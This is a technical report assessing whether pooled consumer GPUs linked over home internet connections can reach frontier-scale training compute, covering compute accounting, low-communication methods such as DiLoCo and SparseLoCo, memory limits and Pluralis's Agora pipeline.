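# Can Pooled Consumer Hardware Reach Frontier Training Compute?

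## What a pooled training run is and how large the frontier is

Pooled training means training one AI model on devices that belong to many owners and communicate over the public internet. A contributor lends a device, such as a gaming PC with a strong graphics card (a GPU, which does many multiplications at once), and an operator starts and coordinates the run. Companies that work this way include Pluralis Research, Prime Intellect and Nous Research. To train the largest models, a single company instead fills a site with a hundred thousand or more specialised chips and runs them as one machine. Whether home computers can ever match that depends first on what the hardware must do during training.

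The recurring example in this report is Pluralis-8B, a language model with 8.6 billion parameters. Pluralis Research trained it over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, and a few of Pluralis's own. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the run and the software behind it.

### One training step

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer combines its input with its weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer predicts the next token. This process is called the forward pass, and it ends in a single number, the loss, which measures how far off the predictions were.

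The backward pass goes from the last layer to the first and calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Together, these sensitivities form the gradient. An optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, which completes the step. The next step does the same with fresh text. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the growth of AI, calculates in its article *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, needed roughly 235,000 such steps at up to 63 million tokens each.

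One chip would take far too long to do this, so engineers divide the work among many. The simplest way is data parallelism. Each device, or group of devices, holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own share of the batch. The replicas then exchange and average their gradients, and all apply the same update. Doing this at every step gives the same result, up to rounding, as processing the whole batch on one machine. But the gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, and the usual exchange scheme moves about twice the gradient's size across each participant's connection at every step.

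Pipeline parallelism splits the model instead. One device holds the first few layers, another holds the next few, and so on. Each block of layers is called a pipeline stage. Activations travel forward through the stages, and gradients travel back. The batch is divided into microbatches so that later stages can work on some while earlier stages process others, rather than sitting idle. No device needs enough memory for the whole model, which matters a great deal for home graphics cards. Pluralis-8B used both methods. Avraham and colleagues split the model into seven stages, placed copies of each stage on many machines, and sent every microbatch through one machine per stage.

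### Why datacentres look the way they do

In ordinary training, every replica of the model starts each step with identical weights, and no device can start the next step until all of them have finished the current one. If chips of different speeds get equal shares of the work, the faster chips spend much of their time waiting, so companies buy one kind of chip and give each the same amount of work.

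The links have to be fast for the same reason, since a chip computes nothing while it waits for data. According to Avraham and colleagues, chips exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second inside a server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers, with delays of a few microseconds. The internet connections they designed for carry tens of megabytes per second (hundreds of megabits), with delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. These connections carry around a thousand times less data per second than the links between servers, and their delays are thousands of times longer.

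Training in lockstep is also fragile. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 identical chips and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Datacentre staff cope by keeping spare machines ready, saving the state of the run often and restarting from the last saved copy. These measures depend on one party owning and controlling the hardware. An operator who borrows strangers' computers can't control when the owners switch them off.

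### Three arrangements that people confuse

Federated learning also trains one model on many people's devices, but its purpose is to leave the data where it is. A phone or a hospital computer trains on its own private records and sends back only the changes to the weights. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) mentions conversations, car telemetry and CCTV recordings as data that owners might open to training if they never had to hand it over. Pooled training normally has no private data to protect. Pluralis-8B was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web text, and the operator wanted only computing power from contributors.

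In federated learning, a device usually makes several updates by itself before it reports back, because phones have slow and unreliable connections. Pooled training has the same problem and uses the same technique, so its replicas train locally for several steps and only occasionally synchronise their weights. This lowers the quality of the model, because the replicas' weights diverge while they train separately.

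A company that links its own datacentres usually has a different motive, which is access to electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how one company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. Each exchange of gradients takes under a quarter of a second, and the network adds less than 1% to the cost of building the datacentres. The plan still has everything else a single-site run has, including one owner, purpose-built links and uniform chips working in lockstep, so its feasibility is very weak evidence about gaming PCs on home broadband.

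The terminology adds to the confusion, since Epoch AI uses "decentralized training" for both linked datacentres and volunteer pools. Kryś and colleagues propose "distributed" for the former and "decentralised" for community-provided compute with no central coordinator, but they concede that no training protocol had become fully decentralised when they wrote. Avraham and colleagues likewise acknowledge that Pluralis-8B depended on particular machines run by the company. Here, "pooled" describes who owns the devices and what connects them, not how much control the operator keeps. The discussion below covers only pooled training, and mainly the part that consumer devices can supply.

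### Counting compute

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point; FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights on every token, a simple rule gives the training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass about four, which gives the 6 in the formula. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and saw 1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6e22 FLOP (a 6 followed by 22 zeros). Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights on each token, so only that fraction enters the formula. The formula also leaves out the compute a model uses to generate text for its own later training, which must be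 counted separately. Training compute refers to the final run alone. Like Epoch AI's figures, it excludes the experiments that precede that run, which can also take a lot of compute.

For a pool, adding up what the manufacturers print on the box gives far too large a number. A more honest measure is effective compute, the centralised training compute that would have produced an equally good model:

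effective compute = rated peak × time online × utilisation × statistical efficiency

Rated peak is the highest FLOP/s the device can theoretically reach. It depends on the number format, so two peaks are comparable only at the same precision. Recent datacentre chips, for example, do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Time online is the number of seconds the device spends in the run.

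Utilisation is the share of the peak that goes into useful training operations, meaning the six per weight per token included in the formula. To save memory, a machine running the Pluralis software discards its intermediate results after the forward pass and recomputes them before the backward pass. It therefore performs about eight operations per weight per token, of which only six count towards utilisation.

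Statistical efficiency is the compute a centralised run would need to produce a model of the same quality, divided by the compute the pool used. A pool can keep every card busy and still have low statistical efficiency if its replicas drift apart or work from outdated weights.

A hypothetical card with a rated peak of 1e14 FLOP/s could in theory perform 8.6e20 FLOP in a 100-day run. If it is online for half the run, at 30% utilisation and 80% statistical efficiency, these factors multiply to reduce its effective compute to about 1e20 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the theoretical total.

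Forecasters often use "effective compute" differently, to mean physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. This report leaves those gains out. They would matter for predicting what a pooled model can do, but much less for comparing it with the frontier, because large companies can usually adopt better methods too. Kryś and colleagues point out that this is true even of methods devised for decentralised training.

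### The yardstick

This report uses 5e26 FLOP as its yardstick for frontier scale. That is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 246 million H100-hours (the H100 is an Nvidia datacentre chip), 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million. It warns of significant uncertainty, since much of this rests on public statements by xAI that are often vague. Dividing the FLOP by the chip-hours gives about 5.6e14 useful FLOP/s per H100, a little under 30% of the chip's 8-bit peak. This is close to the 30% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for its hypothetical 10-gigawatt run, but it is only a weak check because both Grok 4 figures rely on the same statements.

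A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so the yardstick requires

5e26 FLOP ÷ 8.64e6 s ≈ 5.8e19 useful FLOP/s

without a break. At the rate just derived, that is about 100,000 H100s working day and night. The 100 days are a convention, and a pool that took 200 would need only half the speed. Companies have used this lever too: Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Patience has a price, though, because the frontier doesn't stand still in the meantime.

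According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Its table of large models gives estimates of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok-3, released in February 2025. That is a 22-fold increase in 23 months, or almost exactly fivefold a year. At this pace, the frontier grows about 2.4-fold during a 200-day run.

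A 2025 figure for the largest training run is therefore probably too low by now, but a better one is hard to find. In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The summary may have been out of date, since it also listed a site with 700,000 H100-equivalents as the largest AI datacentre when Epoch AI's own data already included a bigger one. Nothing listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* between 4 November and 3 December 2026 appears to be a compute estimate for a 2026 model. Epoch AI's usual fallback is to infer compute from benchmark scores. On models with known compute, that method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and Epoch AI does not apply it to "reasoning" models, which use extra compute when they answer.

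OpenAI has disclosed only some of what is needed to estimate the training compute of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company called it its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at one site in Texas, but gives no FLOP figure. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. At the speed and utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for that generation, 100,000 of them would deliver about 1.4e27 FLOP in 100 days, nearly three times the yardstick. But the length of the run, the number format and the utilisation are guesses, so this figure shows what such a fleet could do and is not an estimate of Astra's training compute.

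Because of this growth, this report also uses a second target of 5e27 FLOP, ten times the yardstick. This target is not an estimate of any model's training compute. Reaching it in 100 days requires 5.8e20 useful FLOP/s. At four to sixfold growth a year, the frontier grows tenfold in 15 to 20 months. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would reach the second target between October 2026 and March 2027.

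The hardware for a run of that size already exists in one place. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the Memphis datacentre of that name at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August 2026. That is enough for roughly 5e27 FLOP in 100 days if all of it worked on a single run at Grok 4's rate per chip, but several companies share the site. According to Epoch AI, the record size for a single AI datacentre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so even the second target may not stay at the frontier for long.

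## How much data home connections must carry

In a pooled run, the replicas exchange all their data over home internet connections, which normally upload more slowly than they download. Epoch AI takes about 60 megabits per second (Mbit/s) as a typical home upload speed. That is 7.5 megabytes per second, or 648 gigabytes (GB) over a full day of uploading at that speed. Actual speeds vary widely. At 300 Mbit/s, which is within the range that Avraham and colleagues designed for, the upload times below would be a fifth as long.

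Suppose a pool trained a model of DeepSeek-V3's size in the ordinary way, exchanging gradients after every step. The usual exchange moves twice the size of the gradient, so at 32 bits per entry each one would take:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 Mbit/s ≈ 8 days

Over roughly 235,000 steps, the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. Epoch AI also calculates that if each exchange can take at most ten minutes, the largest model such a connection can handle has about 600 million parameters, a fourteenth of Pluralis-8B.

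This assumes that each participant exchanges a whole replica. When several devices share a replica, each one exchanges only its own part, which reduces the data per connection, but not enough. Pluralis-8B's seven pipeline stages average 1.2 billion parameters, and an uncompressed exchange of a stage that size would take 22 minutes at 60 Mbit/s. A step in a datacentre run takes under a second, according to Avraham and colleagues.

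Engineers can exchange less often, send less each time, or keep computing while the data travels. Real runs combine these remedies.

### Exchanging less often

In *DiLoCo* ("distributed low-communication" training), Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) let each replica train alone for several hundred steps before it exchanges anything.

1. Every replica starts from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Replica i takes H local steps on its own share of the data. Each is an inner update: θᵢ ← AdamW(θᵢ, gradient on replica i's data). AdamW is the optimizer that most developers use for language models.
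3. Each replica works out how far its weights have moved, and the k replicas average these differences into an "outer gradient": Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ).
4. Every replica applies the same outer update to the old shared weights: θ ← Nesterov(θ, Δ). Nesterov momentum carries over part of the previous outer updates, so changes that keep pointing the same way build up.

If the outer update subtracted Δ from θ, the new weights would be the plain average of all the replicas. Douillard and colleagues tried this and found it performed poorly compared with momentum.

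Only the averaging in step 3 uses the internet. It moves as much data as an ordinary gradient exchange but happens once every H steps. With H = 500, the 5,000 years for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size drop to about 11 years.

DiLoCo's main experiment trained eight replicas of a 150-million-parameter model with H = 500. It reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower perplexity means the model predicts text better). The usual way of spreading the work over more machines, a batch eight times the normal size, reached 15.30 with the same data and compute but communicated 500 times as often. Running eight times as many ordinary steps one after the other, also with the same compute, reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

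Increasing the gap between exchanges from 50 local steps to 1,000 cut traffic to a twentieth and raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Most of these runs began from a model that had already been trained for 24,000 ordinary steps, but starting from random weights made perplexity only about 0.1 worse. A bigger concern is that the largest model tested had only 400 million parameters. The loss of quality also grows with the number of replicas.

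DiLoCo does not make each exchange smaller, and the replicas sit idle until it finishes. In the INTELLECT-1 run, which used datacentre servers, the machines trained for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronising, according to Epoch AI. At 60 Mbit/s, the same exchange of 10 billion 8-bit values would take about 44 minutes, which is longer than the training before it.

### Sending less

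The simplest way to shrink an exchange is quantisation, which means writing each number with fewer bits. INTELLECT-1's 8-bit values took a quarter of the space of 32-bit ones. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, used 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent, so every number becomes a positive or negative power of two. They saw no worse results, even in models with around a billion parameters. The replicas still compute at higher precision, and a receiver adds up the incoming values in 32 bits so that rounding errors do not pile up. For the 671-billion-parameter example, 4-bit values would cut the exchanges from 11 years to about 16 months.

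Researchers have compressed each value to as little as 1 bit, but Epoch AI notes that nobody has yet shown this to work at scale. Even at 1 bit, a dense exchange, which sends every value, is only 32 times smaller than at full precision. Larger savings require leaving out most of the values.

Sparsification does this. A replica can send a random selection of values or, more commonly, the largest ones ("top-k"). The small values matter too, however, because a weight that needs to move slightly in the same direction for a long time would never make the cut. Error feedback deals with this by keeping a running account of whatever a replica has not sent:

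candidate = β × leftover + latest change

sent = the largest entries of the candidate, quantised

new leftover = candidate − sent

If a weight changes by 1 unit every round and the replica sends only values above 5 in that block, the weight's change must accumulate before it is sent. With a decay factor of β = 0.95, its candidate value grows from 1 to 1.95, then 2.85, and passes 5 in the sixth round, when the replica sends the whole accumulated change. The decay limits how much can accumulate. A steady change of 1 per round can never build up beyond 20, so if the cut-off stays fixed, the replica never sends a steady change smaller than a twentieth of the cut-off.

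SparseLoCo combines all of this with local steps. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used it to train a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet, with β = 0.95 and 30 local steps per round. Each replica divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 values and kept the 64 largest in each block. A kept value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to state its position in the block:

uncompressed block: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits

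compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits

The update for the whole model shrinks by a factor of 146, from 288 GB to about 2 GB per replica per round, which a 60 Mbit/s line uploads in a little over four minutes. Of every 14 bits that remain, 12 encode a value's position. In theory about 7.4 bits per position would be enough, but Lidin and colleagues found that an encoding close to this limit added too much overhead.

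They report that a round consisted of 20 minutes of computation and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds they give, which are at most 110 Mbit/s up and 500 Mbit/s down. Uploading 2 GB at 110 Mbit/s takes 143 seconds alone, and downloading the updates of 19 other replicas at 500 Mbit/s takes about ten minutes. If the limits were in megabytes per second, the two transfers would take about a minute and a half, much closer to the reported 70 seconds. This doubt doesn't affect the compression ratio, which follows from the settings. But the 94.5% is weak evidence about what home connections can support, particularly as each replica ran on at least eight Nvidia B200 datacentre chips.

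### Hiding the exchange behind computation

A slow transfer does not delay training if the chips have other work in the meantime. To help with this, *Streaming DiLoCo*, which also uses 4-bit values, changes the original method by dividing the model into fragments of a few layers each and staggering their exchanges. With 100 local steps and two fragments, one fragment synchronises at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the other at steps 150, 250 and so on. For a 108-layer model in three-layer fragments, each exchange would carry a thirty-sixth of the model. This spreads the transfers out over time without changing the total volume.

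The replicas also continue training while a fragment is on its way. When the averaged version arrives a few steps later, each replica blends it with its own:

new fragment = α × local version + (1 − α) × shared version

Setting α = 1 would leave each replica unaffected by the others, and setting α = 0 would discard the steps each replica took on that fragment during the transfer.

Douillard and colleagues simulated the line speed that each method needs to keep chips computing 95% of the time. Ordinary data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. *Streaming DiLoCo* needed between 1 and 5 Gbit/s at all three sizes. Its requirement hardly rises with model size because a larger model takes longer to compute, which leaves more time for the transfer. But 1 Gbit/s is about 17 times Epoch AI's figure for home upload speed. A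 replica made of home graphics cards would probably need less than the simulated speeds because its steps take longer.

The overlap has to be short, though. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) notes that *Streaming DiLoCo* recommends at most five steps, because quality suffers beyond that, and finds the resulting gain in chip use negligible on slow connections. Its own 1.5-billion-parameter runs, with five steps of overlap but no fragments, diverged after about 900 steps with one group of settings and 500 with another. The paper did not reproduce the full *Streaming DiLoCo* method, but its results suggest that splitting the model into fragments keeps training stable as well as spreading the traffic.

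Sparse weight averaging achieves something similar more simply. In SPARTA, which Mohamed Baioumy and Alex Cheema presented on the EXO Labs blog in 2025, each replica trains on its own gradients. The replicas occasionally average a small fraction of their weights, instead of exchanging gradients or accumulated changes. Over many exchanges, they average every weight.

If all replicas derive the same random selection from a shared seed, nobody has to send positions, and everyone has values for the same weights, so they can use an ordinary averaging scheme. For a 1.2-billion-parameter stage, averaging 1% of the weights at 32 bits would take about 13 seconds at 60 Mbit/s, instead of 22 minutes for all of them. (The 1% is only an illustration.)

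Pluralis-8B used an asynchronous version, AsyncSPARTA, in which the averaging runs in the background and no replica waits for it. By the time an average arrives, the local weights have moved on, and overwriting them would erase the latest steps. A delta rule avoids this by treating the average as a correction:

current weight ← current weight + (average − weight at the time of sending)

For example, a replica sends a weight of 0.50, and local training moves it to 0.53 before the average comes back as 0.46. To move towards the other replicas while keeping its own progress of 0.03, the replica adds that progress to the average, which gives 0.49. The average is slightly out of date because the other replicas have also kept training. Avraham and colleagues rely on weights changing slowly enough for this not to matter much.

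### When every replica needs every update

Total traffic depends on how many replicas receive each update, as well as on the update's size. In Covenant-72B, each replica uploaded its 2 GB update to an online storage service, and every other replica downloaded it from there, a pattern called all-gather. The upload suits home lines because it stays at 2 GB however large the pool becomes, but the download grows with every replica that joins. Each replica downloads about 37 GB per round with 20 replicas (39 GB if its own update is included) and 2 terabytes (TB) with 1,000. At 500 Mbit/s, downloading 2 TB takes almost nine hours, compared with 20 minutes of training per round.

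Even if a replica downloaded continuously for those 20 minutes, it would receive only 75 GB, or 38 updates. This form of the method can therefore support at most about 39 replicas of a 72-billion-parameter model on such a line.

All-reduce, the usual scheme in datacentres, avoids this growth. In its ring form, each replica passes partial sums to its neighbour until every replica has the total, and the traffic per replica never exceeds twice the size of the data. But this works best when all replicas send values for the same positions. With top-k selection, each replica sends values for its own set of positions, so the partial sums cover more positions as they pass around the ring. If 1,000 replicas each chose one position in 64 at random, almost every position in the model would have at least one value.

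With gossip, each replica instead exchanges data with only a few others per round. The partners change from round to round, so information spreads through the pool indirectly. Traffic depends on the number of partners, and no replica has to wait for the whole pool. However, replicas no longer hold identical weights after an exchange.

Each replica of a 72-billion-parameter model would have to download roughly the following amounts per exchange. The all-gather and gossip rows are based on 2 GB messages, and the all-reduce rows don't account for the extra rounding that 4-bit partial sums would need.

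| Exchange | Growth with R replicas | 20 replicas | 1,000 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce, 32-bit values | levels off at twice the model | 547 GB | 575 GB |
| All-reduce, 4-bit values | levels off at twice the model | 68 GB | 72 GB |
| All-gather, sparse updates | proportional to R − 1 | 37 GB | 2 TB |
| Gossip, 4 partners | constant | 8 GB | 8 GB |
| Gossip, R/2 partners | proportional to R | 20 GB | 1 TB |

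Beyond about 38 replicas, the heavily compressed all-gather needs more download capacity than a 4-bit all-reduce of the entire model. It still uploads less than the all-reduce, which would send about 72 GB. An operator could add up the sparse updates on a central server and return a single file. Contributors' downloads would then stop growing with the number of replicas, but the run would depend on that server.

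Whether gossip with a fixed number of partners trains well enough therefore matters for large pools. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with up to 128 replicas. Gossip is awkward to combine with sparsification because each replica starts a round from slightly different weights, so an update such as "raise this weight by 0.01" gives the sender and receiver different results. SPICE instead sends the weight's new value, corrected by error feedback. Any partner can interpret that value without the sender's history, so partners can change after every step.

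Cagnasso and colleagues simulated replicas of a 134-million-parameter model that trained on 2.7 billion tokens. Each message contained 3.125% of the weights. Ordinary training reached a loss of 3.17. With four partners per replica, SPICE reached 3.19 at 8 replicas and 3.52 at 128, an increase of 10.3%. When the number of partners was kept at half of all replicas, the loss rose by only 1.3%, to 3.23.

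The paper emphasises that second result, but achieving it sacrifices gossip's main attraction. With 128 replicas, each one sends 3.125% of the weights to 64 partners, or two full models' worth of values per step, the same as an ordinary all-reduce. In a larger pool, SPICE with this rule would send more. In the experiments, sparse messages to many partners worked better than complete messages to a few. Exchanging all weights with two partners produces the same traffic at 128 replicas but gave a higher loss, 3.37. The experiments don't show how to keep both traffic and quality constant as the pool grows.

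The speed tests used eight graphics cards in one machine, with an artificial limit on each connection. At 1 Gbit/s, training a 551-million-parameter model took almost 70 hours with the ordinary method and 26 hours with SPICE and four partners. When Cagnasso and colleagues slowed some of the links to 100 Mbit/s for five minutes, the ordinary method almost halted, while SPICE kept about two thirds of its speed, or 86% when replicas waited only a fixed time for late messages.

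None of the permanent limits went below 1 Gbit/s, however, and the replicas exchanged data after every step. With 16-bit values, each replica of the 551-million-parameter model would upload about 240 megabytes per step to its four partners, which would take about half a minute at 60 Mbit/s. Each configuration also ran only once. In an earlier study of a related method, loss varied by about 0.01 between repeated runs, so the large differences at 128 replicas are probably real, but those at 8 replicas may not be.

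### What bandwidth still limits

Compressing the exchange between replicas still leaves the other traffic in a pool, the signals that pass between pipeline stages. Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes*, using 64 A100 datacentre chips with links throttled to 200 Mbit/s. They adapted an existing model, Llama 3.2 1B, to subjects such as medicine and programming, with eight replicas of eight stages each.

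Without compression, the system processed 1,100 tokens per second. To compress the exchange between replicas, Ramasinghe and colleagues combined *Streaming DiLoCo* with PowerSGD, which approximates a large table of gradients as the product of two much thinner ones. For example, a table of 2,048 by 2,048 values shrinks 64-fold if one thin table has 16 columns and the other has 16 rows. Together, they cut this traffic 640-fold, but throughput rose only to 3,600 tokens per second because the stages were now waiting for signals from each other. Compressing only the signals between stages raised throughput by a factor of 1.4. With both kinds of compression, the system reached 46,500 tokens per second, 43 times the original speed.

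Seven of the eight replicas compressed the signals between stages crudely, by dropping a random 95% of them. On its own, this compression cut accuracy on medical exam questions from 28% to 18%. The eighth replica therefore formed a second, slower circuit that sent everything in full. Its gradients arrived 20 to 25 steps late, too old to apply directly, but they could still be used to identify which directions of change were consistently useful. The seven replicas in the fast circuit strengthened their noisy gradients along those directions and damped the rest.

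This raised medical accuracy to 32%, above the uncompressed run. On other tasks the compressed run scored lower than the uncompressed one, with 34% against 38% on grade-school maths and 0.56 against 0.70 on questions about long stories. In a longer run on 60 billion tokens, the compressed version ran 43 times as fast but scored slightly lower on both reported tests. The repair failed when the fast circuit dropped 99% of the signals or when the slow gradients were 50 steps apart.

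Ramasinghe and colleagues don't claim that this works for training a model from scratch. A finished model needs only small, consistent changes, so old gradients remain useful. In pretraining, the useful directions shift too much, and the researchers predict no benefit based on their analysis. The study is therefore good evidence that home-grade links can support adapting models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, but it provides little evidence about frontier pretraining, which would use nearly all the compute in the yardstick if the pool followed the usual recipe.

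The outlook is better for the exchange between replicas. Epoch AI estimates that 4-bit values and moderate sparsification would have allowed INTELLECT-1 to be eight times larger on the same connections. Training the larger model well would also take proportionally more data, and so 64 times the compute. Overlapping the exchange with computation might add another factor of four. Together, these gains would allow a run of about 1.5e25 FLOP, 3% of the 5e26 yardstick. This isn't an upper limit, because SparseLoCo compresses much more than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI is optimistic that bandwidth won't limit the scale of such runs anytime soon, but warns that many of the techniques remain untested at scale or in combination.

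Splitting each replica across many homes further reduces the data each connection must carry. For a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters and 1,000 replicas, one replica's update would be 27 GB with SparseLoCo's compression. If each replica had a single home connection, it would need about an hour to upload its own update at 60 Mbit/s and five days to download all the others at 500 Mbit/s. If 100 devices in different homes shared each replica, each device would exchange only a hundredth of each update, so the upload would take 36 seconds and the download 73 minutes. An averaging scheme whose traffic doesn't grow with the pool would shorten the download further.

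A home connection thus no longer rules out training a model because of its size. It still limits how many replicas can read each other's updates and how often, and it slows down newcomers, who must first download the current weights. For Covenant-72B, the weights total 144 GB at 16 bits each, which takes 38 minutes to download at 500 Mbit/s. All of these transfers can run in the background for minutes or even hours, but the signals between pipeline stages can't, because a stage has nothing to compute until its input arrives. Every additional split adds another such transfer.

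## Splitting a model across devices with little memory

Pipeline stages need to send each other signals only because a consumer graphics card is too small to hold a large model. During training, a device has to store much more than the weights. With a common mix of number formats, each weight needs 16 bytes:

| Stored for each weight | Bytes | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
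| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Master copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| AdamW's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 | 560 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

AdamW keeps one average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square. The master copy is necessary because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number.

An RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, has 24 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB for an H100 (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *FusionAI*). The newer RTX 5090 has 32 GB. The model in the table would fill 47 RTX 4090s or 35 RTX 5090s, not counting activations. At the same memory per parameter, a single 4090 can train about 1.5 billion parameters and a single 5090 about 2 billion. Smaller number formats help, but even at 4 bits each, the 70 billion weights alone would take 35 GB.

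Agora, the software behind Pluralis-8B, moves the master copy and the averages into the computer's main memory and runs the optimizer on the CPU. That leaves 4 bytes per weight on the card, or 280 GB for the 70-billion-parameter model, which twelve 24 GB cards could hold. But each of the twelve computers would need 70 GB of main memory for the master copy and averages. Pluralis required contributors to have at least 80 GB of main memory, more than most gaming PCs have. The median contributor had 504 GB, which suggests many of the run's consumer cards were in servers or workstations.

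A replica of a large model therefore has to span many cards. Two methods that datacentres use for this send far too much data for home connections. Fully sharded training spreads the weights over all devices, and each device fetches every layer's weights shortly before it needs them. Fetching 140 GB of weights takes 37 minutes at 500 Mbit/s, and each device has to do it at every step. Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside each layer, so the devices must combine partial results at every layer. Engineers normally use it only within a single server. A pipeline sends data only between consecutive stages.

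### One sample's path through Agora

Pluralis-8B has 32 transformer blocks, which are repeating groups of layers, split into seven stages. The head stage has six blocks and the embedding table, which turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The five body stages have four blocks each. The tail stage has the last six blocks and an output layer that scores all 128,256 possible next tokens.

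A worker is a machine with a graphics card that holds one copy of one stage. A trainer is a process that needs no graphics card and holds no weights. The trainer takes a sample of 4,096 tokens from the training text and sends it to a worker in the head stage, favouring faster machines. The worker runs its six blocks and returns the activations, which the trainer saves and passes to a worker in the first body stage. This continues until the tail computes the loss.

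The backward pass runs through the same workers in reverse order. Because workers don't keep their intermediate results, the trainer sends each one its stage's input again, along with the gradient from the following stage. The worker recomputes the results and runs the backward pass for its stage. It keeps the gradients for its own weights and returns only the gradient that the preceding stage needs.

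Recomputing intermediate results saves a lot of memory. Each trainer handles one sample at a time, so Pluralis ran 745 trainers to keep the workers busy. With about 15 workers per body stage, a worker that stored its intermediate results instead might have had to hold them for several dozen unfinished samples. Recomputing adds computation and one more transfer per stage.

The sample has to return to the same workers for the backward pass. Copies of a stage differ slightly between weight exchanges, so a different copy would not reproduce the original results. When Avraham and colleagues let trainers choose a new worker for this pass in a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, the loss was about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps.

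Cards with little memory also limit how many samples a worker can process at once. Trainers always send one sample per request so that any admitted card can handle it. Workers with more memory merge waiting requests into larger batches.

### The square-cube law

Pluralis-8B has a width of 5,120, meaning that each token's vector contains 5,120 values. At 16 bits per value, the activations for one sample take up:

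4,096 × 5,120 × 2 bytes ≈ 42 MB

At 200 Mbit/s, one transfer takes 1.7 seconds. A worker in a body stage typically computed for about 0.28 seconds at a time, so without compression it would have spent most of its time waiting. (Agora sends 32-bit values, which would double the transfer time.)

Larger models have an advantage here. For a stage of L blocks with width d, the amounts per token in the forward pass are roughly:

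values sent ≈ d

operations ≈ 24 × L × d²

Doubling the model's width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation, so the same card needs only half the bandwidth to stay busy. Putting more blocks on a card also reduces the bandwidth it needs, because this adds computation without adding traffic. A faster card needs more bandwidth because it finishes each input sooner.

*Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan et al., 2025) calls this the square-cube law and credits it to SWARM parallelism, a 2023 system for training on unreliable devices. Agora's design resembles SWARM's. The name fits when the number of tokens grows along with the width, because traffic then grows with the square of the width and computation with its cube.

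Memory limits how far an operator can exploit the law, because a block's weights also grow with the square of the width. At a width of 16,384, a single block has about 3.2 billion weights. The weights and their gradients take 13 GB, even with the optimizer's data in main memory, so a 24 GB card could hold only one such block.

### How subspace networks compress the signals

The compression methods that work for weight exchanges work badly for the signals passed between stages. Each stage computes with the errors of earlier stages and adds its own, so the errors can grow exponentially in a deep model. Ramasinghe and colleagues tried to compress the signals 100-fold by keeping only the largest values and, separately, by low-rank approximation, but neither run converged. Quantisation also failed, and it can shrink a 16-bit value at most 16-fold.

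Subspace networks instead change the model so that there is less to send. They rely on the fact that a transformer block adds something to each token's vector and leaves the rest of it in place:

output = input + (attention result × W₁) + (feed-forward result × W₂)

Suppose the vectors had three values, and W₁ and W₂ could only produce results on one plane. Everything the blocks added would lie on that plane, so two coordinates would describe it exactly. A subspace is the equivalent of this plane in more dimensions. In Pluralis-8B, everything the blocks add lies in a subspace of about 51 dimensions, so about 51 coordinates can replace 5,120 values.

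The vector that each token starts with, before the first block, does not fit into the subspace. Ramasinghe and colleagues found that forcing it to fit made the model worse. They therefore divide it into a trainable part inside the subspace and a fixed part, which every worker stores. The sender subtracts the fixed part, and the receiver adds it back:

sent = (vector − fixed part) × U

rebuilt vector = sent × Uᵀ + fixed part

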